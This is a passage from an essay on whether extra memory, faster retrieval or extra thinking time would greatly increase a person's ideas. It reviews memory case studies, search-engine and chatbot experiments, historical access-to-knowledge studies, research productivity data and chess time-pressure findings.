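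The data weakly suggest that the benefit of speed runs out. Simple reaction times rarely fell below about 200 milliseconds, and their link with intelligence was weaker among people with high scores than among those with low ones. Small differences in speed among quick people may mean very little, even if being very slow may be a sign that something is wrong. But the 200-millisecond minimum reflects how long human eyes, nerves and muscles take, and would not apply to a brain in software.

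IQ is also the wrong scale for this question, because it ranks people against one another. A score of 149 means that about one person in 1,900 scores higher. It does not measure how much more someone with that score can work out, so even a reliable prediction of an IQ of 500 would have no clear meaning.

Extrapolating from differences between people could just as easily underestimate the benefit of a larger working memory. If the mathematician could hold forty chunks in mind instead of four, she could compare 780 pairs instead of 6, giving her 130 times as many chances to notice that two chunks belong together. But most of those pairs would be worthless, and she would need a good way to ignore them. If Weigard and colleagues are right that efficiency matters more than raw speed, picking out the few useful pairs could be harder than holding more chunks in mind, and extra capacity might make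 it more difficult.

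## Case reports of people with exceptional or damaged memory

A few people remember far more than everyone else, and a few others can form almost no new memories. Their cases are the closest natural substitute for testing an implant that gives perfect recall.

### Solomon Shereshevsky

Solomon Shereshevsky was a Moscow newspaper reporter who never took notes. This surprised his editor, who suggested that he see a psychologist. In July 1926 he went to the Institute of Psychology, where he met Alexander Luria, then 24. Luria tested him for more than thirty years, as Mecacci recounts in *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* (2013), and described the tests in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968).

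Shereshevsky could memorise long lists of words and a lengthy mathematical formula, and repeat them just as accurately 12 and 16 years later, according to Fornazzari, Leggieri and colleagues (2018), in *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited*. He turned each word into an image, arranged the images in his mind like houses along a street, and recalled the list by imagining himself walking down the street again. Luria relates that Shereshevsky once left out the word "egg" because he had put the egg against a white wall and did not notice it as he passed.

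He also had synaesthesia, in which one sense triggers another, so sounds came to him with colours, tastes and textures. He said the psychologist Lev Vygotsky had a "crumbly, yellow voice". These sensations sometimes distracted him. He found the voice of the film director Sergei Eisenstein so interesting that he couldn't follow what Eisenstein was saying.

Fornazzari and colleagues write that Shereshevsky could not understand poetry, metaphors or abstractions because he could grasp only what he could visualise. In one of Luria's tests, he memorised a table of digits whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, and so on. He didn't notice the pattern and learned the table as if the digits were random. Someone with an ordinary memory who noticed the pattern would have had almost nothing to memorise.

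Shereshevsky's case is the most famous evidence that an exceptional memory can harm thinking, but nearly all of that evidence comes from one book by Luria. The book only briefly discusses Luria's results on how Shereshevsky solved problems, which would matter most for the question of superintelligence, and Mecacci reports that nobody had yet studied the full file in 2013. It is also hard to believe that a man who worked as a reporter and a broker understood no abstractions. Fornazzari and colleagues suggest that he was autistic, but he died in 1958, so nobody can examine him to check.

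His memory was also less complete than its reputation suggests. LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012) point out in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* that it did not extend to his own past. He described living his personal life "as in a haze".

### Remembering nearly every day of one's life

Highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) is almost the reverse of Shereshevsky's ability. The first modern case was a woman researchers called AJ. At 34, she wrote to a laboratory in California about her memory, which she found uncontrollable and exhausting. Given a date from her past, she could say what day of the week it was and what she had been doing.

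After her case became known, many people told the researchers that they had the same ability. LePort and colleagues tested 115 of them by telephone. The first quiz asked for the dates of some public events, such as Jimmy Carter's Nobel Peace Prize, and for the events that happened on other dates. Only 41 people scored at least 50 per cent. The second quiz picked ten random dates from each person's life and asked for the day of the week, a public event from around that time, and something the person had done. Of the 36 who took it, 31 reached the pass mark of 65 per cent, and 11 of those came to the laboratory.

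People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) seem to forget less than others do, rather than take in more. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) asked people with HSAM and a comparison group about events from a week, a month, a year and ten years earlier. Both groups recalled the same number of events from the previous week, but the HSAM group did better at every longer delay.

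People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) have exceptional memory mainly for things about themselves. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviews 20 studies. In one, an experimenter chatted with participants about their lives and told them stories in return. People with HSAM later recalled their own side of the conversation unusually well, but remembered the experimenter's stories no better than other people did. They also beat comparison groups on a few other tests, such as matching names to faces. Their intelligence was generally in the normal range, and they were about as prone to false memories as other people.

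One man in the review, MM, also had encyclopaedic general knowledge. He is perhaps the closest match to the mathematician with the implant, and his intelligence was in the normal range too.

### Does a better memory supply more ideas?

*Individuals with highly superior autobiographical memory do not show enhanced creative thinking* (Daviddi, Orwig and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 Italians with HSAM to 28 people of similar age and education on three creativity tests. In the first, participants listed unusual uses for a brick, a newspaper and a shoe. In the second, they imagined the consequences of unlikely events, such as people gaining the ability to fly. In the third, they saw three words and tried to think of a fourth that linked them, as "bowl" links "dust", "cereal" and "fish".

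| Average score | HSAM | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on public events | 58% | 10% |
| Quiz on random dates | 69% | 3% |
| Uses listed for the three objects | 17.0 | 18.3 |
| Originality of those uses, from 1 to 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Word puzzles solved, out of 30 | 17.2 | 17.7 |

None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant, but the study had so few people that it could have missed a moderate benefit. On the combined creativity scores, the data are compatible with an HSAM advantage of up to 0.56 standard deviations for the object task and 0.73 for the imagined consequences. The HSAM group was more than five standard deviations ahead on the memory quizzes, so even an advantage of 0.73 would mean only about 0.14 standard deviations more creativity for each standard deviation of extra memory.

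The participants also sorted their ideas into those they remembered and those they had just thought of. Remembered ideas made up 67 per cent of the uses in the HSAM group and 62 per cent in the comparison group. Most of the uses therefore came from memory, but the HSAM group's much larger store of personal memories hardly added to the number. Perhaps remembering events from one's own life is little help in thinking of uses for a brick. The study does not rule out that a perfect memory for proofs might help a mathematician more.

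How memories come to mind may also matter. *A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Cleary and colleagues, 2026) describes a newly identified person whose memories very often arrive without deliberate search. A researcher would like to recall the right lemma this way, but the memories in HSAM are of the person's own life, and nothing suggests that they bring up useful analogies.

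### Memory champions

Winners of memory competitions memorise packs of cards and strings of digits, mostly by mentally placing images along a familiar route, as Shereshevsky did. This technique, the method of loci, dates back to ancient Greece and Rome. *Enhancing Organizational Memory Through Virtual Memoryscapes* reports that beginners can memorise dozens of items on their first try.

Experts memorise much faster. According to *Delaying memory decline*, Alex Mullen memorised the order of 52 playing cards in 19.4 seconds. The order of a shuffled pack contains about 226 bits, so he took in 11.6 bits per second, nearly the same as Tommy Cherry's rate for the Rubik's cube.

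A man known as C.L. set a world record by reciting 67,890 digits of pi. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist* that he had an image for every pair of digits from 00 to 99 and linked the images into stories. The stories make the digits easy to recall, but they have nothing to do with the mathematics of pi. If a mathematician learned theorems this way, almost none of the links between them would help her prove anything.

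In the early 2000s, the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and colleagues scanned the brains of leading competitors from the World Memory Championships. According to *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory*, the competitors showed more activity than other people while memorising in regions that deal with spatial memory, including part of the hippocampus, which fits their use of imagined routes to memorise. *Enhancing Organizational Memory* says that such people have neither exceptional intellects nor abnormal brain structures. However, *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* compared 23 leading competitors with carefully matched people and found that the competitors had a larger hippocampus. They may have been born with it, or years of practice may have enlarged it.

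Training studies show that people can learn the skill memory champions use. Martin Dresler and colleagues taught beginners the method of loci, and after six weeks they could recall more than twice as many words as before. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* cites this work as evidence that such training can reorganise large brain networks. Training can therefore bring someone much of the way to a champion's memory for lists without an implant. There is little sign that champions think better as a result, though researchers have mostly tested their memory.

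### Amnesia and imagination

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could read the same magazine day after day as if it were new, though his measured intelligence remained normal, as McGill University's *the man who forgot everything* (2013) recounts. Someone with his memory loss could solve a short puzzle but could not work on a conjecture for two years, because each morning they would have forgotten the previous day's progress.

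Amnesia also affects imagination. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five patients and ten healthy people to imagine and describe being in places such as a museum, a pub or a castle. On a scale from 0 to 60 for richness, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1. The patients tended to see separate images rather than a single scene.

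The researchers then gave one patient pictures of suitable objects, along with sounds and smells, so he did not have to think of any details himself. His descriptions did not improve. He seems to have had enough material but been unable to combine it. The result comes from only one patient, but it counts against the idea that a better supply of facts is enough.

Some people with amnesia can still imagine scenes. One of the five patients, P01, did as well as the healthy participants. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes another patient, Jon, who could also do this. Both men had lost about half the volume of their hippocampus, but scans showed activity in what remained. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (2014), Mullally and Maguire found that patients could work out how events might have gone differently about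 as well as other people.

Creativity tests showed a larger difference. Melissa Duff and colleagues (2013) gave a standard set of tests to five patients with hippocampal damage and ten healthy people. The patients averaged 57 on the verbal part and 75 on the drawing part, while the healthy group averaged 102 on both. When asked for uses for cardboard boxes, one patient thought of two, recycling them and building a fort. A matched healthy person thought of 26, including making a suit of armour. The instructions stayed in view throughout, so the patients did not score lower simply because they forgot the task.

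*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* sets out two reasons why memory and imagination might go together. One is that people imagine things by recombining pieces of past experience. If so, more memories might give a person more to combine. The other is that remembering and imagining both depend on the ability to build a coherent scene. In that case, damage to the hippocampus harms both abilities, but adding memories to a healthy brain would not improve imagination.

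An experiment with healthy people gives some support to the first theory. *Creativity and Memory* (Madore, Addis and Schacter, 2015) found that people listed more uses for objects, and more varied ones, after brief practice at recalling a recent event in detail. The practice did not help them with the word puzzles. It also gave them no new memories to draw on, so the benefit probably came from how they searched the ones they already had.

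### When forgetting helps

Suppose a spring stretches by one centimetre for each weight hung on it. A student hangs one, two, three and four weights and measures 1.1, 1.9, 3.1 and 3.9 centimetres, so every measurement is off by a millimetre. A cubic curve can pass through all four points exactly, but because it fits the errors as well as the pattern, it predicts that six weights will stretch the spring by only 1.1 centimetres. The best straight line misses every point slightly but predicts 5.9 centimetres, close to the correct answer of 6.

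Jorge Luis Borges imagined an extreme case in his 1942 short story *Funes the Memorious*. Funes is a young Uruguayan who, after a head injury, perceives and remembers everything, including the shapes of the clouds on a given day. He can reconstruct a whole day from memory, but this takes him a whole day. The narrator suspects that Funes is not very capable of thought, because "to think is to forget differences, to generalize, to abstract". Funes is fictional, so he provides no evidence about memory, although Fornazzari and colleagues discuss him alongside Shereshevsky as though he were a second case.

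The real cases only weakly support Borges. Shereshevsky missed the pattern in the table of digits, and Talbot and colleagues report that people with HSAM score lower on flexible thinking, especially tolerance of ambiguity. But they otherwise reason about as well as other people, so remembering thousands of ordinary days evidently does not stop them from generalising.

The student with the spring can also draw the straight line without forgetting any of her four measurements. Forgetting helps a mind that can't ignore details when it needs to. An implant that stored everything but showed it only on request would probably do little harm, while one that constantly overwhelmed its owner with details might do a lot.

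### Too few people to find a genius

Nearly a hundred people with HSAM have come to researchers' attention since AJ, and none is known for a great scientific discovery. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that people with extraordinary memories should make more than their share of discoveries. If one person in 10,000 makes a major discovery, and HSAM makes this ten times as likely, a group of 100 people with HSAM would still have about a 90 per cent chance of including no discoverer.

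Researchers also chose these people for their memories, and in none of the studies did they look for someone who combined a nearly perfect memory with the highest reasoning ability. Such people may exist. The mathematician John von Neumann could reportedly quote books word for word years after reading them. His memory may have contributed to his discoveries, but his other abilities were so unusual that we cannot tell from his case how much.

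## Search tools and access to knowledge: experiments and history

Few people have a near-perfect memory, but billions can look up almost any published fact in seconds, so instant retrieval is much easier to study than near-perfect memory. Psychologists have tested how saved files and search engines affect what people remember and what ideas they come up with. Economists have studied what happened when scientists suddenly lost or gained access to other people's work.

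### The Google effect

In 2011, the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner asked people to type 40 pieces of trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Some participants believed the computer would save what they typed, and others believed it would erase it. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled about 30 per cent of them, while those who expected them to be saved recalled about 20 per cent. Telling people to memorise the statements made little difference. In another experiment, people remembered which folder a statement was in about twice as often as they remembered the statement itself.

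This became known as the Google effect, although the participants did not use Google. Heersmink (2016) points out in *The Internet, Cognitive Enhancement, and the Values of Cognition* that the statements were in folders on a laboratory computer and that forgetting them had no consequences. People may try harder to remember a route if forgetting it means getting lost.

The best-known failure to replicate Sparrow and colleagues' paper concerns a different experiment from the one on the Google effect, although the effect itself has a reputation for failing to replicate. In that experiment, they asked people hard trivia questions and then timed how quickly they identified the colour of words on a screen. People were slower with words such as "Google", as if the questions had made them think of the internet. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, records that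 Colin Camerer and colleagues did not find this in 2018 (*p* = 0.26 in the first round, and 0.45 after they added a second). Sparrow objected that the replication had shown each word several times and used outdated computer terms from 2006. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (Hesselmann, 2020) corrected both problems, using newer words such as "Spotify", and still found no sign of the effect. After hard questions, participants took 821 milliseconds for internet words and 825 for other words.

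The finding about saved statements has held up better. Two later experiments reproduced it, but only when participants had learned in a practice round that the computer saved files reliably.

The size of the effect is hard to summarize in one figure. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect, but the outcomes were as different as recall, brain activity and confidence in one's own intelligence. Individual results ran from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. If the highest figure were right, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other 999 times in 1,000, which is not believable for this kind of experiment.

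Forgetting trivia would hardly matter if a computer could always supply it. However, Heersmink quotes the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield's worry that people who remember only where to find facts cannot connect them into a view of their own. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) provides some support for this. When people saved a word list, they formed weaker memories of the individual words and of the links between them, such as which ones were kinds of fruit. The mathematician might therefore be less likely to notice that two lemmas belong together if she relied on her implant to remember both. But remembering a word list takes little thought, whereas she would usually have to work through a lemma to use it.

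### What saving frees people to do

Saving information can also help people learn something else. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, Stone and Storm had 20 students study a list of ten nouns for 20 seconds, then either save the file or close it without saving. The students then studied a second list, counted backwards for 20 seconds, and tried to recall the second list. They remembered 43 per cent of its words if they had saved the first list and 33 per cent if they had not, a difference of one word. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or the first list was very short.

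Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, repeated the experiment with paper word lists. Fifty students put the first list in either a folder or a shredder, then studied a second. The students recalled an average of 3.89 words from the second list after saving the first and 3.29 after shredding it. This is a gain of 18 per cent, or 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 to 0.93 in the original experiments. The benefit evidently does not require an implant or even a computer.

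The benefit may also extend beyond memory. *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) reports that saving material helped people with other demanding tasks immediately afterwards. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm suggests that saving might even help people think of new ideas, because old information would interfere less. This is plausible because breaks sometimes help people forget a misleading approach, but the word-list experiments did not test it. *Digital amnesia*, a paper on screenshots, cautions that the benefits of saving may be brief.

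These results give reason to expect external memory to help people form ideas, if only slightly. They do not show that it makes working memory much larger. The students remembered more of the second list because saving the first let them stop trying to remember it, so saving changed what they held in mind more than how much they held.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People who can look up an explanation may think they understand it better than they do. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested this in nine experiments in 2015, summarised in Carter and Gordon's *What is Google Doing to Us?* (2017). Some participants searched online for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, and those who had searched rated themselves higher.

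The act of searching, and not just the information it provides, seems to inflate people's confidence. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) report four experiments in which people who searched for explanations rated their own ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo quizzed people on what they had studied. Those who had found the material through a search did worse than those who had received it directly, but were at least as confident that they had learned it.

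Adrian Ward's 2021 experiments are the most relevant to an implant, because one varied the speed of the search. According to the World Economic Forum's *How can the internet change our perception of our own intelligence?*, people who answered ten general knowledge questions with Google expected to do better on a later test without it. When Ward delayed the search results by 25 seconds, the extra confidence disappeared. In another experiment, people answered 50 questions with either Google or Wikipedia and later had to say where each answer came from. Google users were more likely to think they had known an answer themselves.

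An implant that delivered facts instantly, with no visible page or search box, might make this confusion worse. The mathematician could think she understood a theorem when she had only retrieved its statement, and stop working on it too early. Carter and Gordon reply that if the extended mind theory is right, some of what she can retrieve is her own knowledge, so her confidence might not be mistaken. But even if the theorem counts as her knowledge, she may not be able to use it. Participants in the quiz experiments had learned less, regardless of what we count as part of their minds.

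### Brainstorming with a search engine or a chatbot

Psychologists have also tested whether search tools help people produce ideas, with tasks such as listing unusual uses for a brick. Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people to brainstorm with or without Google. Individuals with Google did not do noticeably worse, but they tended to find the same suggestions, often in the same order. When the researchers pooled the lists as if people had worked in groups, larger groups without Google produced more distinct ideas than those with it. Oppenheimer gives the example of naming things you can spread. A search quickly turns up butter and jam, and someone who starts there may never think of rumours or disease.

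A tool can therefore give each person more ideas while reducing the total number of different ideas in the group. Suppose ten people each have ten ideas, six of which nobody else in the group has. Together they have 60 ideas that only one person thought of. With a search engine, each person might have 12 ideas, but if only three of those are unique to that person, the group has 30 such ideas.

Chatbots seem to help individuals come up with creative ideas more than search engines do. In 2024, Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung published five experiments in which people worked on problems such as choosing a gift for a teenager or designing a dining table. Judges rated ideas as more creative when people had used ChatGPT than when they had used Google or no technology. The gain was clearest for small improvements on familiar things and weaker for radically new ideas.

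Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar pattern in fiction that year. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story, some of whom could get up to five story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people who could get five ideas as 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful, meaning suitable for publication and further development. People who scored low on a creativity test gained most of this benefit, while the most creative writers gained little or nothing. Stories written with AI ideas were also about a tenth more similar to one another.

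The loss of variety can be much larger. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-examined Lee and Chung's data in 2025. In one task, which was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, while all the ideas from people without ChatGPT were. Nine people who had never met gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

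These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than the models of 2026, so the individual gains could now be larger. The similarity is less of a problem for one person who wants to be superintelligent than for a scientific field whose members all consult the same system. But a chatbot is a poor test of retrieval, because it proposes new combinations as well as finding old facts. The contrast with Google suggests that much of the chatbot's advantage comes from doing part of the thinking.

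### When scientists lost or gained access

Brainstorming sessions last minutes, so they cannot show what better access to knowledge does over a career. In a few historical cases, access changed for reasons unrelated to the scientists' ability.

The First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until the mid-1920s. In a 2018 paper, the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied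 on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

Access to other people's ideas helps scientists produce their own, and the quality of what they can read matters a great deal. But the war also stopped visits, conferences and letters. Some of the decline may have come from losing contact with colleagues who could point out a mistake or suggest a problem, and a searchable library would not replace them.

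During the Second World War, from 1942, the American government let publishers reprint German-owned scientific books without the owners' permission, and prices fell. A set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry went from about $2,000 to $400. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared these books with Swiss ones, whose copyrights the government left alone because Switzerland was neutral. They found that a 10 per cent lower price went with 43 per cent more citations in new research. Much of the gain came from scientists at less wealthy universities, which could not previously afford the books.

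A citation shows that somebody used a book, but not that they needed it to come up with an idea. A chemist who could suddenly afford Beilstein might have cited it instead of something else. The 43 per cent is therefore an estimate of how much more scientists used certain books, and the increase in the total number of ideas was probably much smaller.

Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley measured Wikipedia's influence on scientific writing with a randomised experiment. They commissioned new Wikipedia articles on chemistry topics, published a randomly chosen half, and withheld the rest. They then compared the wording of later journal papers with both sets. The published articles affected about one in every 300 words in related papers. This is impressive for a free encyclopaedia that scientists rarely acknowledge using, but the experiment shows only that Wikipedia changed what scientists wrote about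 and how, not that it helped them discover more.

A study of patent libraries measures output more directly. Between 1975 and 1997, before patents were available online, the American patent office expanded a network of local libraries where inventors could read them. Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger found that patenting near a new library rose by 8 to 20 per cent compared with similar areas. Inventors also began to draw on work from further away and from other fields, as we would expect if the libraries gave them new material to combine. Once patents were on the internet, having a library nearby no longer made a difference.

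| Change in access | What the researchers measured | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign science cut off after 1914 | Papers, Nobel nominations, new scientific terms | Twice the decline for users of the top 1% as for users of the top 3% |
| Cheaper German books from 1942 | Citations to those books | 43% more for each 10% cut in price |
| New local patent libraries, 1975–1997 | Patents by local inventors | 8% to 20% more |
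| New chemistry articles on Wikipedia | Wording of related papers | About 1 word in 300 |

All four studies are about people who could not easily get something they needed. The mathematician can already find most papers in her field within a minute, so making the search instant should help her less than the patent library helped an inventor in 1980.

Easier access might also narrow what scientists read. In 2008, the sociologist James Evans found that as journals put more back issues online, researchers cited fewer and more recent articles. He suggested that people browsing printed volumes used to come across useful things by accident, while a search takes them straight to what others already cite. Vincent Larivière and colleagues disputed Evans's result, finding that citations had become more widely spread over the twentieth century.

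### More researchers, but less progress from each

If instant search had greatly increased the number of ideas people have, the overall record of research should show it. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known study of that record, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = number of researchers × productivity per researcher

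The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so each researcher achieved less than an eighteenth as much. They found similar declines in output per researcher in work on crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth from new ideas is therefore 23/41, or about 56 per cent, of its earlier rate.

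Productivity per researcher fell by half about every 13 years, and it kept falling after search engines became common around 2000. Over 15 years, this trend would reduce productivity to about 45 per cent of its starting level. If search engines had made every researcher ten times as productive over that period, it would have risen to about 4.5 times that level. Such a rise would be very hard to miss, unless something else became ten times worse at the same time.

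Bloom and colleagues' figures could easily hide a smaller benefit from search tools, because they combine the difficulty of the problems, the quality of the tools and the efficiency of universities and companies into one number. Measured productivity would fall by half if problems became four times as hard while search tools doubled what each researcher could do. It would also fall by half if problems were no harder and search tools did nothing, but researchers had to spend half their time on grant applications. The average researcher may also have become less talented as the profession grew, which would lower measured productivity too.

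The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages, which makes sense for economic growth but is a questionable way to count ideas. If a team adds one tonne per hectare to crop yields every decade, going from two tonnes to three is a 50 per cent gain, but going from six to seven is only 17 per cent. The team still adds the same tonnage each decade, but by Bloom and colleagues' measure its productivity has fallen by two-thirds.

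In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones offered one explanation for why research might be getting harder. He argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he called the burden of knowledge. He found in American patent data that inventors had become more specialised, more likely to work in teams, and older at the time of their first patent. A year later, he reported that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produced their best-known work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

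This is probably the best historical argument for perfect memory. Somebody who never forgot anything might finish training sooner or master two fields instead of one. If the implant saved the mathematician all six years, and she would otherwise have had 30 productive ones, she would have 20 per cent more time to make discoveries. The gain could be larger if the extra knowledge also let her combine fields that hardly anyone knows in combination.

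But Jones's data have the same problem as Bloom's. Scientists would also do their best work later if universities made them wait longer for a permanent job or their own laboratory. And perfect recall would only partly shorten a scientist's training, because much of it consists of learning to use knowledge through years of exercises and failed attempts.

### Engramme and infinite memory

At least one company, Engramme, promises to provide perfect recall soon. The neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman founded it with the computer scientist Spandan Madan. In April it was discussing a valuation of up to $1 billion with investors, according to Bloomberg's *Harvard’s Kreiman Seeks $100 Million to Build AI Memory Tech* (2026). In a manifesto (2026), the company promises "perfect and infinite memory" and predicts that once recall takes no effort, "the nature of thought itself changes".

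The product indexes its user's emails, documents, photos and meeting transcripts. The Harvard Independent's *Harvard’s Gabriel Kreiman thinks artificial intelligence can fix what the brain gets wrong* explains that the product tracks what the user is doing and brings up relevant items without the user having to search. For example, it might show someone writing a paper an article they read three years earlier. For now it works through devices such as phones and smart glasses, though Kreiman hopes eventually to put it inside the brain.

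Unprompted recall of this kind might remind the mathematician of a lemma she has forgotten reading. But it would draw mainly on her own past experience, so it would not supply a lemma she had never come across.

Engramme's evidence is mostly about demand. In *What do people need to remember?* (2026), the company asked 134 people to note whenever they had to search for something they once knew. After it excluded questions that general knowledge could answer, 1,940 remained. The most common type concerned the person's own recent actions, such as the name of a café visited the previous weekend. Other people wanted to know where their car keys were or whether they had taken their vitamins. About a fifth of the questions came up at work. The study shows that people would find a better memory convenient, but it did not test whether the product improves anyone's memory or gives them more ideas.

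Results from a different system suggest that perfect recall is still some way off. *MemCog* (2026) describes an AI assistant that also brings up memories unprompted. In a test of this ability, its top five suggestions included about 60 per cent of the memories they should have, although about 90 per cent of what it offered was relevant. Engramme uses its own methods, so these results don't measure how well its product works. The Harvard Independent calls perfect memory an aspiration.

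### How many more ideas?

Better retrieval seems to give people more ideas, and the best available estimate of how many comes from the patent libraries. If the mathematician became 20 per cent more productive, the top of that range, she would finish her two-year proof in 20 months. Faster search would probably help her less than that, because she already has the internet and those inventors did not. A tool that brought her the right result from an unfamiliar field could save her far more time on a particular problem, perhaps the whole two years, but nobody has measured how often a missing result holds mathematicians up.

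A tenfold gain from search alone looks very unlikely. Researchers have had nearly instant access to much of the world's published knowledge for over two decades, so an effect that large should have appeared in Bloom and colleagues' figures. Those figures end before AI systems did much research themselves, so they are evidence only about tools that find existing ideas.

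## Extra time and extra memory in chess and in language models

Tournament organisers often give grandmasters a tenth of their usual time, so we can see how much their play depends on it. Researchers can add time as well as cut it for chess programs and language models, by letting the same program run for a second or for an hour. A chess position does not change while the player thinks, so extra time has the same effect as extra speed.

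### Grandmasters in a hurry

Chess ratings use the Elo scale. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player should win this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

A chess player with a 100-point lead in Elo rating has an expected score of 64 per cent against the lower-rated player. A 200-point lead raises this to 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead to 91 per cent. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500.

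In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that the best players got to good moves much sooner than other experts, without considering many more moves. Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that de Groot judged the world champion Max Euwe to understand a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. William Chase and Herbert Simon later attributed this to pattern recognition. Through years of practice, a player becomes familiar with many configurations that suggest good moves. If experts rely mainly on recognition, they should play almost as well when they have to hurry.

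Gobet and Simon tested this in 1996 with matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once. His rating in these matches was 2646, compared with his usual 2750 (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026, *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*). Gobet and Simon thought the drop was small, but van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas pointed out that it would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth (2007, *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*). His results also varied widely. When Gobet added four more matches, the median rating was 2682, and the middle half of his ratings spanned about 200 points.

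Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games between the same grandmasters at two speeds. With about three minutes per move, the players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves. With less than 30 seconds, they made 6.85. Chabris and Hearst called this a substantial increase and concluded that search (working out possible moves and replies) matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet concluded the opposite, arguing that if search were the key to chess skill, cutting the time to a sixth should have increased blunders by much more than 36.5 per cent. Neither side had a theory that predicted how large the increase should be, so the data could not settle the disagreement.

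Counting only blunders also misses the small errors that decide many games between strong players. Vidulich and Tsang therefore added up every loss in 104 pairs of games by 20 grandmasters. Players had about three minutes per move in one set of games and 7.5 seconds in the other. They lost an average of 0.20 of a pawn per move in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in the fast games.

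The strongest evidence for recognition seems to be *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, in which Burns (2004) found that results in five-minute games, which allow less than 5 per cent of the normal time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings. But this measures how players rank against one another, and the ranking would stay the same if everyone's play got equally worse, so the result is compatible with a large loss of quality. Van Harreveld and colleagues also found that rating differences predicted results less well as time limits got shorter. They concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones, although haste may also simply make results depend more on luck.

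How much extra time helps depends on whether the first idea is good. In a laboratory study by Moxley and colleagues, which Vidulich and Tsang review, chess players thought aloud for five minutes about each position. The stronger players kept the first move they mentioned in 73 per cent of easy positions but only 22 per cent of hard ones. Their final moves were better than their first moves, especially in the hard positions.

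In real games, however, moves that take longer tend to be worse. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) examined more than 215,000 moves by professional players. In games with at least two hours per player, players were about two percentage points less likely to find the best move for each extra minute they spent thinking about a move. This doesn't show that thinking longer makes moves worse, because players spend more time on positions they find hard, and the analysis could not fully adjust for that. Moves were slightly better when players had more time left on the clock.

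Kasparov's matches give us a rough guess about a faster brain. Suppose that having a sixth of his usual time lowered his rating by 104 points, and that each sixfold increase in time would raise it by the same amount. A ten-thousandfold speed-up is about 5.1 sixfold increases, so it would add about 535 points and take him to roughly 3285. He would then score about 96 per cent against his ordinary self. This estimate is probably too high, because in the programs that researchers have tested, each further increase in time tends to help less.

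### What doubling the time is worth to a program

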